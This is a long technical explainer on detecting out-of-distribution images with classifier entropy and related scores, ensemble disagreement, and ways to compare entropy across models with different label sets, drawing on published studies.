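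Overlap almost disappeared in a fine-tuned network that had been pre-trained on ImageNet, and the density score averaged 100.0%. As before, the network and the images also differed in this comparison. Still, a network that has learned a thousand classes has many features it doesn't need for its new, smaller label set, and these can help distinguish an unknown object.

### Objects that share features with known classes

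In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. Fur or four legs would be enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both. The feature vectors of dogs fell almost entirely among those of cats, and a detector that measures distance from the training clusters had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

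In another example, a network trained only on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with almost the same range of confidence as for real trucks. No entropy threshold can separate two groups of images that have the same entropies.

A dog looks little like a truck to people, so the network must have relied on other cues. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) measured how little of an image a confident prediction needs. At each step, they masked the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image that mattered least to the network's confidence, looking for a minimal set of remaining pixels that still gave the predicted class a probability of 99%. On average, fewer than 5% of the 1,024 pixels, or about 50, were enough. On ImageNet, a network needed only 9% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, the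 remaining pixels were mostly on the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues also asked four people to classify CIFAR-10 images with 95% of the pixels masked. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks were slightly more confident on these masked images than on the originals.

The pixels left after masking still contain information about the class. New networks trained only on masked images could classify other masked images about as accurately as ordinary networks classify full ones. Some of that information could lie in which pixels the first network selected rather than in their colours. But the cues that an already trained network uses are largely specific to that network. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its masked images correctly, while a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

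These images all show known classes with most of the picture hidden, so the study doesn't measure entropy on unknown classes. But it suggests how images from unknown classes could get confident predictions. If about 50 pixels can be enough for "truck", some pictures of dogs may contain a similar pattern by chance.

Networks trained on a narrow range of images may be at particular risk. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) considers networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as a single kind of medical image. The paper argues that training discards the features all these images share, because they don't help to tell the classes apart. Such a network can classify a picture without first detecting that it is a medical image. The paper reports an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which should be easy to reject, and finds that features from a pre-trained network solve the problem.

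### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that a foreign object in an image was usually harder to detect when its colour differed from that of the part the image classifier relies on. The pattern is similar to the result of a well-known psychology experiment, in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

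Anthony and colleagues ran their largest tests on networks trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Some photographs contained ink marks or colour charts, which the networks had never seen in training. They sorted these photographs by whether the ink or chart was close in colour to a lesion, and compared 40 detectors on the two groups. Average AUROC was lower on the dissimilar colours, by 7.1 points for detectors that use the network's internal features and by 1.5 points for detectors that use the output or the last layer of features, such as MSP.

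The two groups of photographs might have differed in something besides colour, so the researchers also recoloured the charts digitally. Most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours. On chest X-rays, the researchers changed the object of interest, the heart. With networks trained on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, a feature-based detector found small bright squares more easily than dark ones, by 6.3 points of AUROC. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to find, by 4.3 points. This is good evidence that what the network learns to classify affects which foreign objects a detector misses.

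One explanation for the effect is that differences in a foreign object's colour tend to lie along directions in which the features of training images already vary a lot, and many feature-based detectors give those directions less weight. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several of these detectors.

The effect on entropy is probably small, although the 40 detectors included MSP but not the plain entropy of a single network. MSP's AUROC did fall from 58.8% to 45.3% on metal nuts with ink marks, but that test had only 16 inked images. On pills, it fell by 0.1 points.

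Most of the photographs also show a familiar kind of lesion with ink or a chart beside it, so a detector should accept them under the class-based definition. A clinic might still want a warning, because purple ink lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy by 20 points.

### Is a classifier answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures share a cause that no better score can remove. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about which known label to assign, but a detector has to judge whether the image comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only on known classes never learns to do that.

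A classifier can be uncertain about an image of known classes and confident about an image of an unknown class. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk, so the classifier should be uncertain about which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with the unknown classes of ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only about 60%. ImageNet networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three unknown sets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for entropy.

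Li and colleagues extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty, which researchers often estimate from the disagreement between many plausible models. As training images of the known classes accumulate, the plausible models become more alike and disagree less, but unknown objects don't become any rarer. In a small test with three known classes, Li and colleagues found that detection of unknown objects got worse as they added training data.

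An extra class for everything unknown has the weakness that Bendale and Boult described. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen" things. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

On small images, entropy usually detects unfamiliar classes far better than guessing, so uncertainty about labels and unfamiliarity are clearly related in practice. The argument shows that detection isn't guaranteed, but the examples don't show that it generally fails. A network with two or three classes needs very few features, and "striped" is a single class chosen to illustrate the problem. More classes alone may not be enough, though, since overlap was greatest for the network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

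Li and colleagues agree that MSP is highly competitive with newer methods and that pre-training on many classes generally helps. But they also show why some of the improvement is misleading. Several of the best networks in their comparison had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its unknown classes, so the "unknown" objects were not new to them.

To estimate the limit of what better scores could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. A real detector would not have the unknown images to train on. On ImageNet-OOD, the classifier's error was still more than 5%, even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might separate some images that a linear one can't.

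Four years earlier, Pearce and colleagues had suggested treating the ability to capture epistemic uncertainty as a matter of degree, which offers a reply. They also noted that methods designed to capture this uncertainty typically improve on the AUROC of softmax scores by only 1 to 5 points. On this view, softmax is an imperfect detector that developers can improve by giving the network more varied features.

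Detectors that don't use labels also fail on some kinds of image, so developers currently have to weigh their mistakes against entropy's. Yang et al. (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?*, prove that such a detector fails when what it learns is unrelated to the labels. For example, a model that groups animal photographs by their backgrounds could miss a new species in a familiar forest. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator, used as a detector, failed badly on textures. They recommend developing methods that directly estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution.

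## How can entropy be compared between models trained on different label sets?

The safest method is to rank an image's entropy against the entropies the same model gives to images of its known classes, then compare ranks between models. Raw entropies are misleading because their maximum depends on the number of classes. For example, 1.5 nats is 65% of the maximum for a model with 10 classes but only 22% for a model with 1,000. Dividing by the maximum corrects for the number of classes, but not for the similar classes that large label sets tend to contain, which raise entropy even on images of known classes.

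### Two corrections for the number of classes

The usual correction is normalised entropy, H / ln K, which runs from 0 to 1 for every label set.

Another option is exp(H), the effective number of classes. An output spread evenly over n classes has an entropy of ln n, so exp(H) is n. For an uneven output, exp(H) is the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. An entropy of 1.5 nats corresponds to about 4.5 classes, whatever the size of the label set.

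| Output | K | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split between two classes | 10 | 0.69 nats | 0.30 | 2 |
| Even split between two classes | 1,000 | 0.69 nats | 0.10 | 2 |
| 90% for one class, the rest shared evenly | 10 | 0.54 nats | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| 90% for one class, the rest shared evenly | 1,000 | 1.02 nats | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| Even split among all classes | 10 | 2.30 nats | 1 | 10 |
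| Even split among all classes | 1,000 | 6.91 nats | 1 | 1,000 |

Normalised entropy measures how close a model's output is to a uniform distribution, while the effective number of classes is the number of equally likely classes that would give the same entropy. The two measures can rank models differently. If two models each give 90% to one class and spread the rest evenly over their other classes, the model with more classes looks less certain by the effective number but more certain by normalised entropy.

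A network with ordinary training often divides its probability for an unknown object among a few classes that share the object's features, and there is no reason for the number of those classes to grow at the same rate as the label set. Normalised entropy would be a natural scale if unknown objects made a model spread its probability over all its classes. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) trains networks to do this with a loss term that raises the entropy on examples of unknown objects, which ordinary training lacks.

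Papers also define the correction differently. *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (Conde, Barros and colleagues, 2023) measures entropy in bits and divides it by the number of classes, K, instead of by the logarithm of K. The maximum is then 0.33 for 10 classes and 0.16 for 30, so a 30-class model can look half as uncertain as a 10-class model only because it has more classes. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 0.010. A 10-class model that gives 99% to one class and spreads the rest evenly scores 0.011, so it would look less certain than a 1,000-class model that gives every class the same probability.

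Using models with different label sets doesn't affect Conde and colleagues' conclusions, because they compare calibration methods on one model at a time. They show the results for a CIFAR-10 model and a model for aerial photographs in separate figures. The bar heights in the two figures aren't directly comparable because they are on different scales.

A detector based on a single model has the same AUROC whether it uses entropy, normalised entropy, exp(H) or entropy divided by K, because all four put the images in the same order.

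### Similar classes and shared groups

Suppose a 1,000-class model is given an image of a dog and divides its probability evenly among eight dog breeds. Its entropy is 2.08 nats and its normalised entropy is 0.30. A ten-class model that divides its probability evenly between "cat" and "ship" has the same normalised entropy, even though its probability is split between an animal and a vehicle, while all of the first model's probability is on dogs.

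To separate these cases, we can sort the classes into groups and split the entropy into two parts:

H(fine) = H(group) + Σ P(g) × H(fine within g)

H(fine) is the entropy over all the classes. H(group) is the entropy over the groups, where the probability of each group g, P(g), is the sum of the probabilities of its classes. The last term is the average entropy within the groups, weighted by P(g). The table applies this to three outputs, each with its probability split evenly among eight classes.

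| Eight equally likely classes | Total entropy | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight breeds of dog | 2.08 nats | 0 | 2.08 nats |
| Four breeds of dog, four kinds of truck | 2.08 nats | 0.69 nats | 1.39 nats |
| One class from each of eight groups | 2.08 nats | 2.08 nats | 0 |

To compare the 1,000-class model with a CIFAR-10 model, we can group its classes into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. All the dog breeds go into "dog" and all the trucks into "truck". The output split among eight breeds becomes 100% "dog", with an entropy of zero, the same as when a CIFAR-10 model assigns "dog" a probability of 100%.

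Many of the 1,000 classes, such as "keyboard", don't fit into any of the ten groups. Leaving them out and rescaling the rest would be a mistake, because an output with 99% for "keyboard" and 1% for a dog breed would become 100% "dog". An eleventh group for everything else avoids this, but the CIFAR-10 model can't give that group any probability, so the two models' entropies still have slightly different ranges.

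Entropy between groups can also mislead when the groups contain different numbers of classes. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 classes are dogs and the only two groups are "dog" and "not dog". A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes gives 12% to "dog" and 88% to "not dog". The entropy between the groups is 0.37 nats, about half the maximum of 0.69, so a completely uncertain prediction looks like a strong preference for "not dog".

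Grouping also hides some unknown classes. When a dog breed is missing from the larger model's 1,000 classes, the main sign may be that the model spreads probability over several other breeds. Grouping combines those probabilities into "dog", which is correct for the CIFAR-10 model's task but removes the warning that the larger model's user needs.

### Why detection gets worse with more classes

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, measured how the size of the label set affects detection. They drew random sets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, trained a model on each set, using 700 images per class, and tested MSP on unknown plants, scenes and textures. The average share of unknown images that MSP missed (FPR95) rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000.

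The amount of training data can't explain this. In the main test, the total number of images grew with the number of classes. Huang and Li also ran a version with the total fixed at 35,000 images, which leaves 35 per class when there are 1,000 classes. Detection then worsened even faster. On the unknown plants, FPR95 rose by 57 points between 50 and 1,000 classes, compared with 42 in the main test.

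But the label sets differed in more than size. Fifty classes drawn at random from ImageNet are mostly very different from one another, while the full thousand include many similar classes. The larger sets also cover more of the visual world, so the same unknown plants are more likely to resemble a known class. Comparing 100 random classes with 100 dog breeds would help separate these effects. The experiment also measured MSP rather than entropy, though the two usually give similar results.

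Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, attribute weaker detection on ImageNet to its similar classes. The classes of CIFAR-10 are easy to tell apart, so a familiar image usually gets a high top probability. In ImageNet, a familiar image can get a low top probability because several classes, such as dog breeds, look alike, and the detector then flags the image as unknown. To keep accepting 95% of known images, the user has to loosen the threshold, which lets more unknown images through.

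Huang and Li's method supports this explanation. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gave each group its own softmax with an extra class called "others". During training, a picture of a dog counts as its breed in the animal group and as "others" in the remaining seven. An unknown object should get a high "others" probability in every group, so the detector's score is the lowest of the eight "others" probabilities.

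For the main comparison, Huang and Li retrained only the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so both kinds of softmax used the same features. Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.2% for both. The table also includes KL matching, an existing score that measures how far an output is from the typical output for each known class.

| Last layer and score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, MSP | 77.0% |
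| Ordinary softmax, KL matching | 54.3% |
| Eight groups by meaning, "others" score | 40.0% |
| Eight random groups, "others" score | 68.3% |
| 789 groups by meaning, "others" score | 81.4% |

Since the features did not change, they must already have contained much of the information needed to detect these unknown images, and MSP did not use it. This also helps explain why pre-training on many classes can improve detection even though a large label set makes it worse. The extra classes give a network richer features but make the softmax output harder to interpret.

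Most of the benefit depends on grouping the classes by meaning, which lowered FPR95 by 37 points, compared with 9 for random groups. Splitting the classes into 789 groups gave a worse result than MSP.

Training the "others" class requires no images of unknown objects, because each group uses the known images from the other groups. But those images cover only part of what a camera might see. On textures, which look like none of the eight groups, the method had an FPR95 of 60%, compared with 50% for KL matching.

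KL matching needs no retraining. It works better than MSP when there are many similar classes, perhaps because it has a separate standard for each class. If photographs of huskies usually produce an output spread over several sled dogs, then a new output with the same spread is close to what the model normally gives for a husky. But KL matching compares every image with every class, so it takes longer as the label set grows. In Huang and Li's test, it took 21 minutes for 60,000 images, compared with 3 minutes for MSP.

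### MaxLogit and generalised entropy

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative, MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit without applying softmax. A low value suggests that the image is from an unknown class. Unlike a softmax probability, a class's logit doesn't fall when similar classes also have high logits. Three invented outputs from a 1,000-class model show the difference.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Entropy | Largest logit |
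|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known dog, eight plausible breeds | 12 for eight classes, 0 for the rest | 0.12 | 2.09 nats | 12 |
| Unknown object, two candidates | 8 for two classes, 0 for the rest | 0.43 | 2.00 nats | 8 |
| Unknown object, one weak candidate | 5 for one class, 0 for the rest | 0.13 | 6.40 nats | 5 |

MSP ranks both unknown objects as more familiar than the dog. Entropy correctly ranks the object with a weak candidate as less familiar than the dog, because most of that object's probability is spread over 999 other classes, but it narrowly misranks the other object. Only the largest logit ranks the dog as clearly more familiar than both.

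In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, switching from MSP to MaxLogit barely changed average AUROC on CIFAR-10 (90.1% to 90.2%) but raised it from 76.0% to 85.8% on a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. About half of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene, it rose only from 61% to 64%. On an ImageNet network, MaxLogit raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on textures but lowered it from 89% to 79% on one kind of random noise.

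The advantage on photographs of new classes may therefore be smaller than the averages suggest. Newer evidence from smaller label sets is more favourable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the strongest scores on VGG-13 networks for nearby unknown classes were mainly MaxLogit and energy, a related score that combines all the logits.

MaxLogit doesn't put different models on the same scale either, so a value of 8 may be high for one network and low for another. One reason is that the largest of 1,000 logits tends to be higher than the largest of ten. If the logits were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the largest would average about 1.5 for ten classes and 3.2 for 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that logits are unaffected by the number of classes because they don't have to sum to one, but this is true only of each logit, not of the maximum. Training techniques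 such as label smoothing can also lower the largest logit.

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) went back to the probabilities with *GEN*, a generalised entropy score for any pre-trained softmax classifier. The documentation of a detection library, DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, gives the formula as

GEN = Σ pᵢ^γ (1 − pᵢ)^γ

where the sum runs over only the k largest probabilities and the recommended value of γ is 0.1. The small exponent gives much more weight to minor candidates. In ordinary entropy, a class with a probability of 0.001 contributes about 2% as much as a class with 0.5. In GEN it contributes 58% as much. A slight departure from a confident prediction, which ordinary entropy would barely register, can therefore change the score noticeably.

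This sensitivity would be a problem with a large label set. A class with a probability of one in a million still adds 0.25 to the sum, so 999 of them would add about 250, far more than the most likely classes add. Keeping only the largest probabilities prevents this and, according to DEEL's documentation, makes the score more robust to small variations.

Keeping only the largest probabilities does not make GEN scores comparable between models with different numbers of classes. If we keep the top ten, a ten-class model that spreads its probability evenly scores 7.9. A 1,000-class model that does the same scores only 5.0, even though its output is more uncertain, because each of the ten terms is smaller and the other 990 are dropped.

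Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that GEN, like some other simple scores, was better at detecting misclassified images from known classes than images from unknown classes. However, their training sets were all far smaller than ImageNet, and GEN's designers intended it for large-scale problems.

### A warning from multiple-choice questions

McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that a mismatch in the number of classes can make a useless detector look excellent. The tests used language models that answer multiple-choice questions, where each answer option is a class.

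The models use evidential deep learning, which gives each class an amount of evidence eᵢ of zero or more. Their uncertainty score, called vacuity, is K / S, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of eᵢ + 1 over all classes. With four classes and 16 total units of evidence, S is 20 and the vacuity is 0.20. Mistakenly setting K to 5 in the numerator without changing S raises the vacuity to 0.25, even though the model has not changed.

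McNamara trained a language model, Llama3-8B, on science questions with four options and treated other question sets as unfamiliar. An earlier study's published code had scored two of those sets as if every question had five options, although 99.5% have four. On the easier set, vacuity had an AUROC of 85.5% when scored with five options, but only 54.6%, close to guessing, with the correct number.

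Normalising entropy did not prevent the error, because in the published code the extra option also received evidence, taken from the model's score for the letter E, and this changed the probabilities. With one of the two training methods, the AUROC of normalised entropy on the same set fell from 90.6% to 59.5% after the correction. When McNamara changed only the K in the vacuity formula, normalised entropy on these questions stayed the same, because it was still calculated from the original four probabilities.

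McNamara notes that this problem does not transfer directly to ordinary image classifiers, because a CIFAR-10 network returns ten probabilities for every image, known or unknown. But it can still occur when someone combines scores from models with different numbers of classes. Suppose a ten-class model usually gives entropies around 0.5 nats and a 1,000-class model around 1.5 nats, and neither model's entropies differ between known and unknown images. If a test used the first model's scores for known images and the second model's scores for unknown ones, detection would appear nearly perfect.

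McNamara also proves that adding the same number of options with no evidence to every question, known and unknown, leaves AUROC unchanged, because every vacuity score goes through the same increasing function and the questions stay in the same order. In one test, treating only the unfamiliar questions as having eight options raised the AUROC from 58.1% to 92.6%, while treating all questions that way left it at 58.1%. The practical advice is to compare scores only when K is the same and not to rely on normalisation. Two image classifiers with different label sets can't meet that condition, so their scores need a different kind of comparison.

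### Ranking each image against known ones

Comparing an image's entropy rank under each model avoids the need for a common scale. For each model, the rank of a new image is the share of reference images that have lower entropy than it does. The reference images come from that model's own known classes and were not seen in its training.

Suppose each model has 1,000 reference images, and both see the same new picture:

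| | 10-class model | 1,000-class model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.9 nats | 3.0 nats |
| Normalised entropy | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Effective number of classes | 2.5 | 20 |
| Reference images with lower entropy | 960 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Rank | 96% | 90% |

The larger model appears less certain on the first three measures, but by rank the picture is more unusual for the smaller model. With a threshold of 95%, only the smaller model would flag the picture, and each model would flag about 5% of its own known images.

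The rank is the same whether we use raw entropy, normalised entropy, exp(H) or entropy divided by K. The average rank of the unknown images is the AUROC. In the toy set used earlier to explain AUROC, the three unknown images scored higher than two, three and four of the four known images respectively, so their ranks are 50%, 75% and 100%, which average to 75%.

The reference images should be held out from training, because networks are usually more confident on their training images, and ranking against those would make ordinary new images look strange. The reference images should also resemble what the model will see in use. If they are sharp and the new images are blurry, a high rank may only reflect the blur. A thousand reference images are enough for most purposes, since the standard error of a rank near 95% is then about 0.7 percentage points.

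Ranking against all known images doesn't fully solve the problem of similar classes. If a 1,000-class model spreads its probability for a dog image over eight breeds, the image's entropy might rank at 90% among all images from the model's known classes, yet be ordinary among dogs. We could rank it only against reference images that the model also labels as dogs. The reference set would then be smaller, and with 50 dog images the rank could move only in steps of two percentage points.

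Two models can give an image the same entropy rank but differ in how likely they are to be right. Conde and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 that classified 94.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and another that classified 72.8% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If entropy separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly in both, the wrong answers would be the top 5.8% by entropy for the first model and the top 27.2% for the second. An image at the 90th percentile would then be classified correctly by the first model and incorrectly by the second. To know how often a model is right at a given rank, we need labelled images and a separate check of its calibration.

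Recalibrating a model can also change the ranks. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the logits by the same number. This preserves the order of the classes for each image but can change the order of the images by entropy. For example, a three-class model might produce logits of 10, 10 and 0 for one image and 2, 0 and 0 for another. The entropies are 0.69 and 0.67 nats, so the first prediction looks slightly less certain. Dividing the logits by two changes the entropies to 0.71 and 0.98 nats, which reverses the order. The reference entropies therefore have to be recalculated after every recalibration.

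Entropy is hardest to compare when an image's class is in only one model's label set. For example, computer keyboards are one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes but not one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If a keyboard image's entropy ranks at 98% for the CIFAR-10 model and 20% for the ImageNet model, both models are behaving correctly. But the same two ranks could come from a strangely lit cat that is hard for only the CIFAR-10 model to classify, or from an object in neither label set that the ImageNet model confidently mislabels. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at which classes the models predicted.

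## When models share a label set, does high entropy mean they disagree?

High entropy doesn't necessarily mean that models disagree, because they can all assign similar, spread-out probabilities to an ambiguous image. Models can also disagree when their entropy is low, if they confidently predict different labels. On images from unknown classes, the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to become uncertain together, so their disagreement usually detects these images less well than their entropy does. Disagreement is more useful when each member is confident, or when a developer has trained the members to differ.

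### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Suppose M models share a label set, and model m gives class c a probability of pₘ(c). The ensemble's prediction is the average of their outputs:

p̄(c) = (p₁(c) + … + p_M(c)) / M

Its entropy, the ensemble entropy, is −Σ p̄(c) ln p̄(c). Writing out the average in place of the first p̄(c) gives

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) ln p̄(c)

Because ln p̄(c) equals ln pₘ(c) − ln(pₘ(c) / p̄(c)), this splits into two parts:

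H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) ln(pₘ(c) / p̄(c))

Ensemble entropy is the sum of the members' average entropy (the part that contains H(pₘ)) and the mutual information (the rest). The mutual information measures how far the models' outputs lie, on average, from their mean, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if all the outputs are identical.

Two pairs of models with the same average output show how differently the total can divide:

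| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Certain and opposed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.69 nats | 0 | 0.69 nats |

A developer who looks only at the averaged output cannot tell these pairs apart. A developer who runs only one of the models sees an entropy of 0.69 nats in the top row, where the models agree, and zero in the bottom row, where they disagree.

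When the models' average entropy is very high, they cannot disagree much. With K classes, ensemble entropy cannot exceed ln K, so mutual information cannot exceed ln K minus the average entropy. With ten classes and an average entropy of 2.0 nats, it is at most 0.30 nats. Andreas (2021) hypothesised in a research note that an ensemble's disagreement is not a generally useful sign of unfamiliar images because it depends on the models. Andreas considers what happens as the members get better at recognising such images, meaning that their outputs get closer to uniform. By the bound above, their mutual information then falls towards zero, so disagreement becomes a worse way to detect these images.

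Away from that ceiling, the arithmetic allows almost any combination of entropy and disagreement. Which combinations occur depends on how trained networks behave.

### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is whether the models' top classes differ. Vote entropy extends this to more than two models by counting each model's top class as one vote and taking the entropy of the vote shares. If the top class is "cat" for seven of eight models and "dog" for the other, the vote entropy is 0.38 nats.

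Other measures compare the full lists of probabilities. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists, so it runs from 0 to 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same quantity as mutual information when every model has equal weight, and papers use both names.

The table compares these measures on three pairs of models whose only classes are "cat" and "dog". It shows the probability each model gives to "cat".

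| Probability of "cat" | Different top class? | Vote entropy | Total variation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | Yes | 0.69 nats | 0.02 | 0.0002 nats |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | No | 0 | 0.39 | 0.14 nats |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | Yes | 0.69 nats | 0.98 | 0.64 nats |

The first pair has the highest possible vote entropy but almost no mutual information, so whether high entropy means disagreement depends on how we measure disagreement. When models are unsure, a tiny difference can change which class ranks first, so high entropy makes different top classes more likely. Mutual information is high only when the individual predictors are confident but inconsistent with one another, as *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) puts it.

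### Disagreement on unknown ImageNet classes

Many researchers expected disagreement between models to reveal unfamiliar images. Training forces the models to agree on familiar images but does little to constrain their answers on others, so those answers should differ more. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that demonstrations of this idea tend to use simple, low-dimensional data, and they test it on photographs.

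They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 of the ImageNet classes, changing only the random seed. They then tested the ensemble on nine sets of images from outside those classes, including similar ImageNet classes, plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise. The table shows FPR95 (lower is better). Energy combines all of a network's logits into one score.

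| Score | Similar ImageNet classes | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | Average of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 82.3% | 70.8% | 59.2% | 62.1% |
| Ensemble entropy | 80.9% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| Average entropy of the members | 80.4% | 66.5% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | 84.2% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| Energy, one network | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.2% | 47.7% |
| Average energy of the members | 80.5% | 57.4% | 40.1% | 43.4% |

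On some sets, mutual information was 30 to 40 points worse than the entropy of a single network. It was still informative, with an average AUROC of 83.5% compared with 86.0% for single-network entropy. But mutual information takes five networks to compute, so users will want it to outperform single-network entropy.

Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to the success of the formula's other term, the members' average entropy, which was usually high on unknown images. Strong disagreement is less likely when all the members are unsure. The ceiling described above only partly explains this, since ln 200 is 5.30 nats, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The members probably also spread their probability over much the same classes.

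They also compared known and unknown images with the same average entropy. Mutual information was about the same for both groups, so it added little information beyond average entropy. On textures, mutual information was slightly higher, and ensemble entropy did beat average entropy. Ensemble entropy is the sum of average entropy and mutual information. It behaved almost exactly like average entropy because mutual information varied much less from image to image.

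The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information, which measures disagreement, outperformed the other scores. This set was built from images that a ResNet had labelled with confidence, the kind that entropy is most likely to miss. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually confident about these images and so could disagree with one another.

### Why ensembles help anyway

Ensembles detect unknown images better than single networks do, even if disagreement between their members is a poor signal. Xia and Bouganis argue that this is because each member is a separate detector and the members make different mistakes. Suppose five networks give an unknown image entropies of 0.2, 1.6, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.4 nats, and an image is flagged as unknown when its entropy is above 1.0. The network at 0.2 would miss the image on its own, but the average is 1.3, so the ensemble detects it.

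They support this with Jensen's inequality. If we convert each member's entropy to a probability that the image is unknown, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average of the members' log losses. For example, if an image is unknown and two detectors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that it is, their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The averaged probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51. This shows why averaging detectors tends to help, though it does not guarantee a better AUROC.

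On this account, any good score should improve when averaged over an ensemble, and energy did. One network scored by energy had a lower average FPR95 than the ensemble of five scored by entropy. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from changing the score than from training four more networks. Energy did not have this advantage on the similar ImageNet classes, however.

### Training models to disagree

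The networks in that test differed only in their random seeds, which may not produce enough variety. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, found that small networks trained from different starting weights often ended up very similar. They instead train the models to disagree, but only on unknown images.

Their method needs a batch of unlabelled images that already includes some of the unknown classes. In their example, a hospital collects a week's X-rays, some of which may show a new disease. The method makes several copies of a trained classifier and gives each copy its own false label for the whole batch. One copy might learn to call everything in the batch "cat", and another "ship". At the same time, every copy continues to train on the original labelled images.

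If the batch includes a truck, the false label "cat" conflicts with all the labelled trucks in the training set, so the copy is slow to learn it. A false label on an object from an unknown class conflicts with much less of the training set, so the copy learns it sooner. Țifrea and colleagues stop training when accuracy on held-out known images is highest. By then the copies should still agree on trucks but give different answers for the unknown object. They prove that a suitable stopping point exists for a simplified two-layer network.

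Țifrea and colleagues used images from unknown classes in their main tests. In the hardest comparisons, they trained on half the classes in a dataset and used the other half as unknowns. With five CIFAR-10 classes known and five unknown, their disagreement score, the average total variation distance between models, had an AUROC of 91%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ensemble. But half the images in the unlabelled batch were from the unknown classes, and the test images came from the same mixture. They say the method does not suit real-time detection or very rare outliers. It is better for finding more examples of a class that has already begun to appear.

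*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes the need for unlabelled images by encouraging the models to disagree on training images that are hard for the ensemble to classify. To save computation, all five models share the early layers of one pre-trained network, and only the last two layers differ.

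One measure of disagreement is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability that any model gives each class. With five models, the sum is 1 if they are all certain of the same class and 5 if each is certain of a different one. For two models, the sum is 1 plus their total variation distance.

An ordinary ensemble with this shared design hardly disagreed. On OpenImages photographs of unknown classes, its five models gave an average of only 1.23 different answers. The models trained to disagree gave 4.11 on these photographs and 4.68 on iNaturalist, but only 1.36 on known images. Their accuracy on known images was lower, at 82.9% compared with 85.5% for the ordinary ensemble.

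Rubinstein and colleagues also tested their ensemble on ImageNet-C, which contains images of known classes with added noise, blur and similar damage. The version that best detected this damage classified only 1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly.

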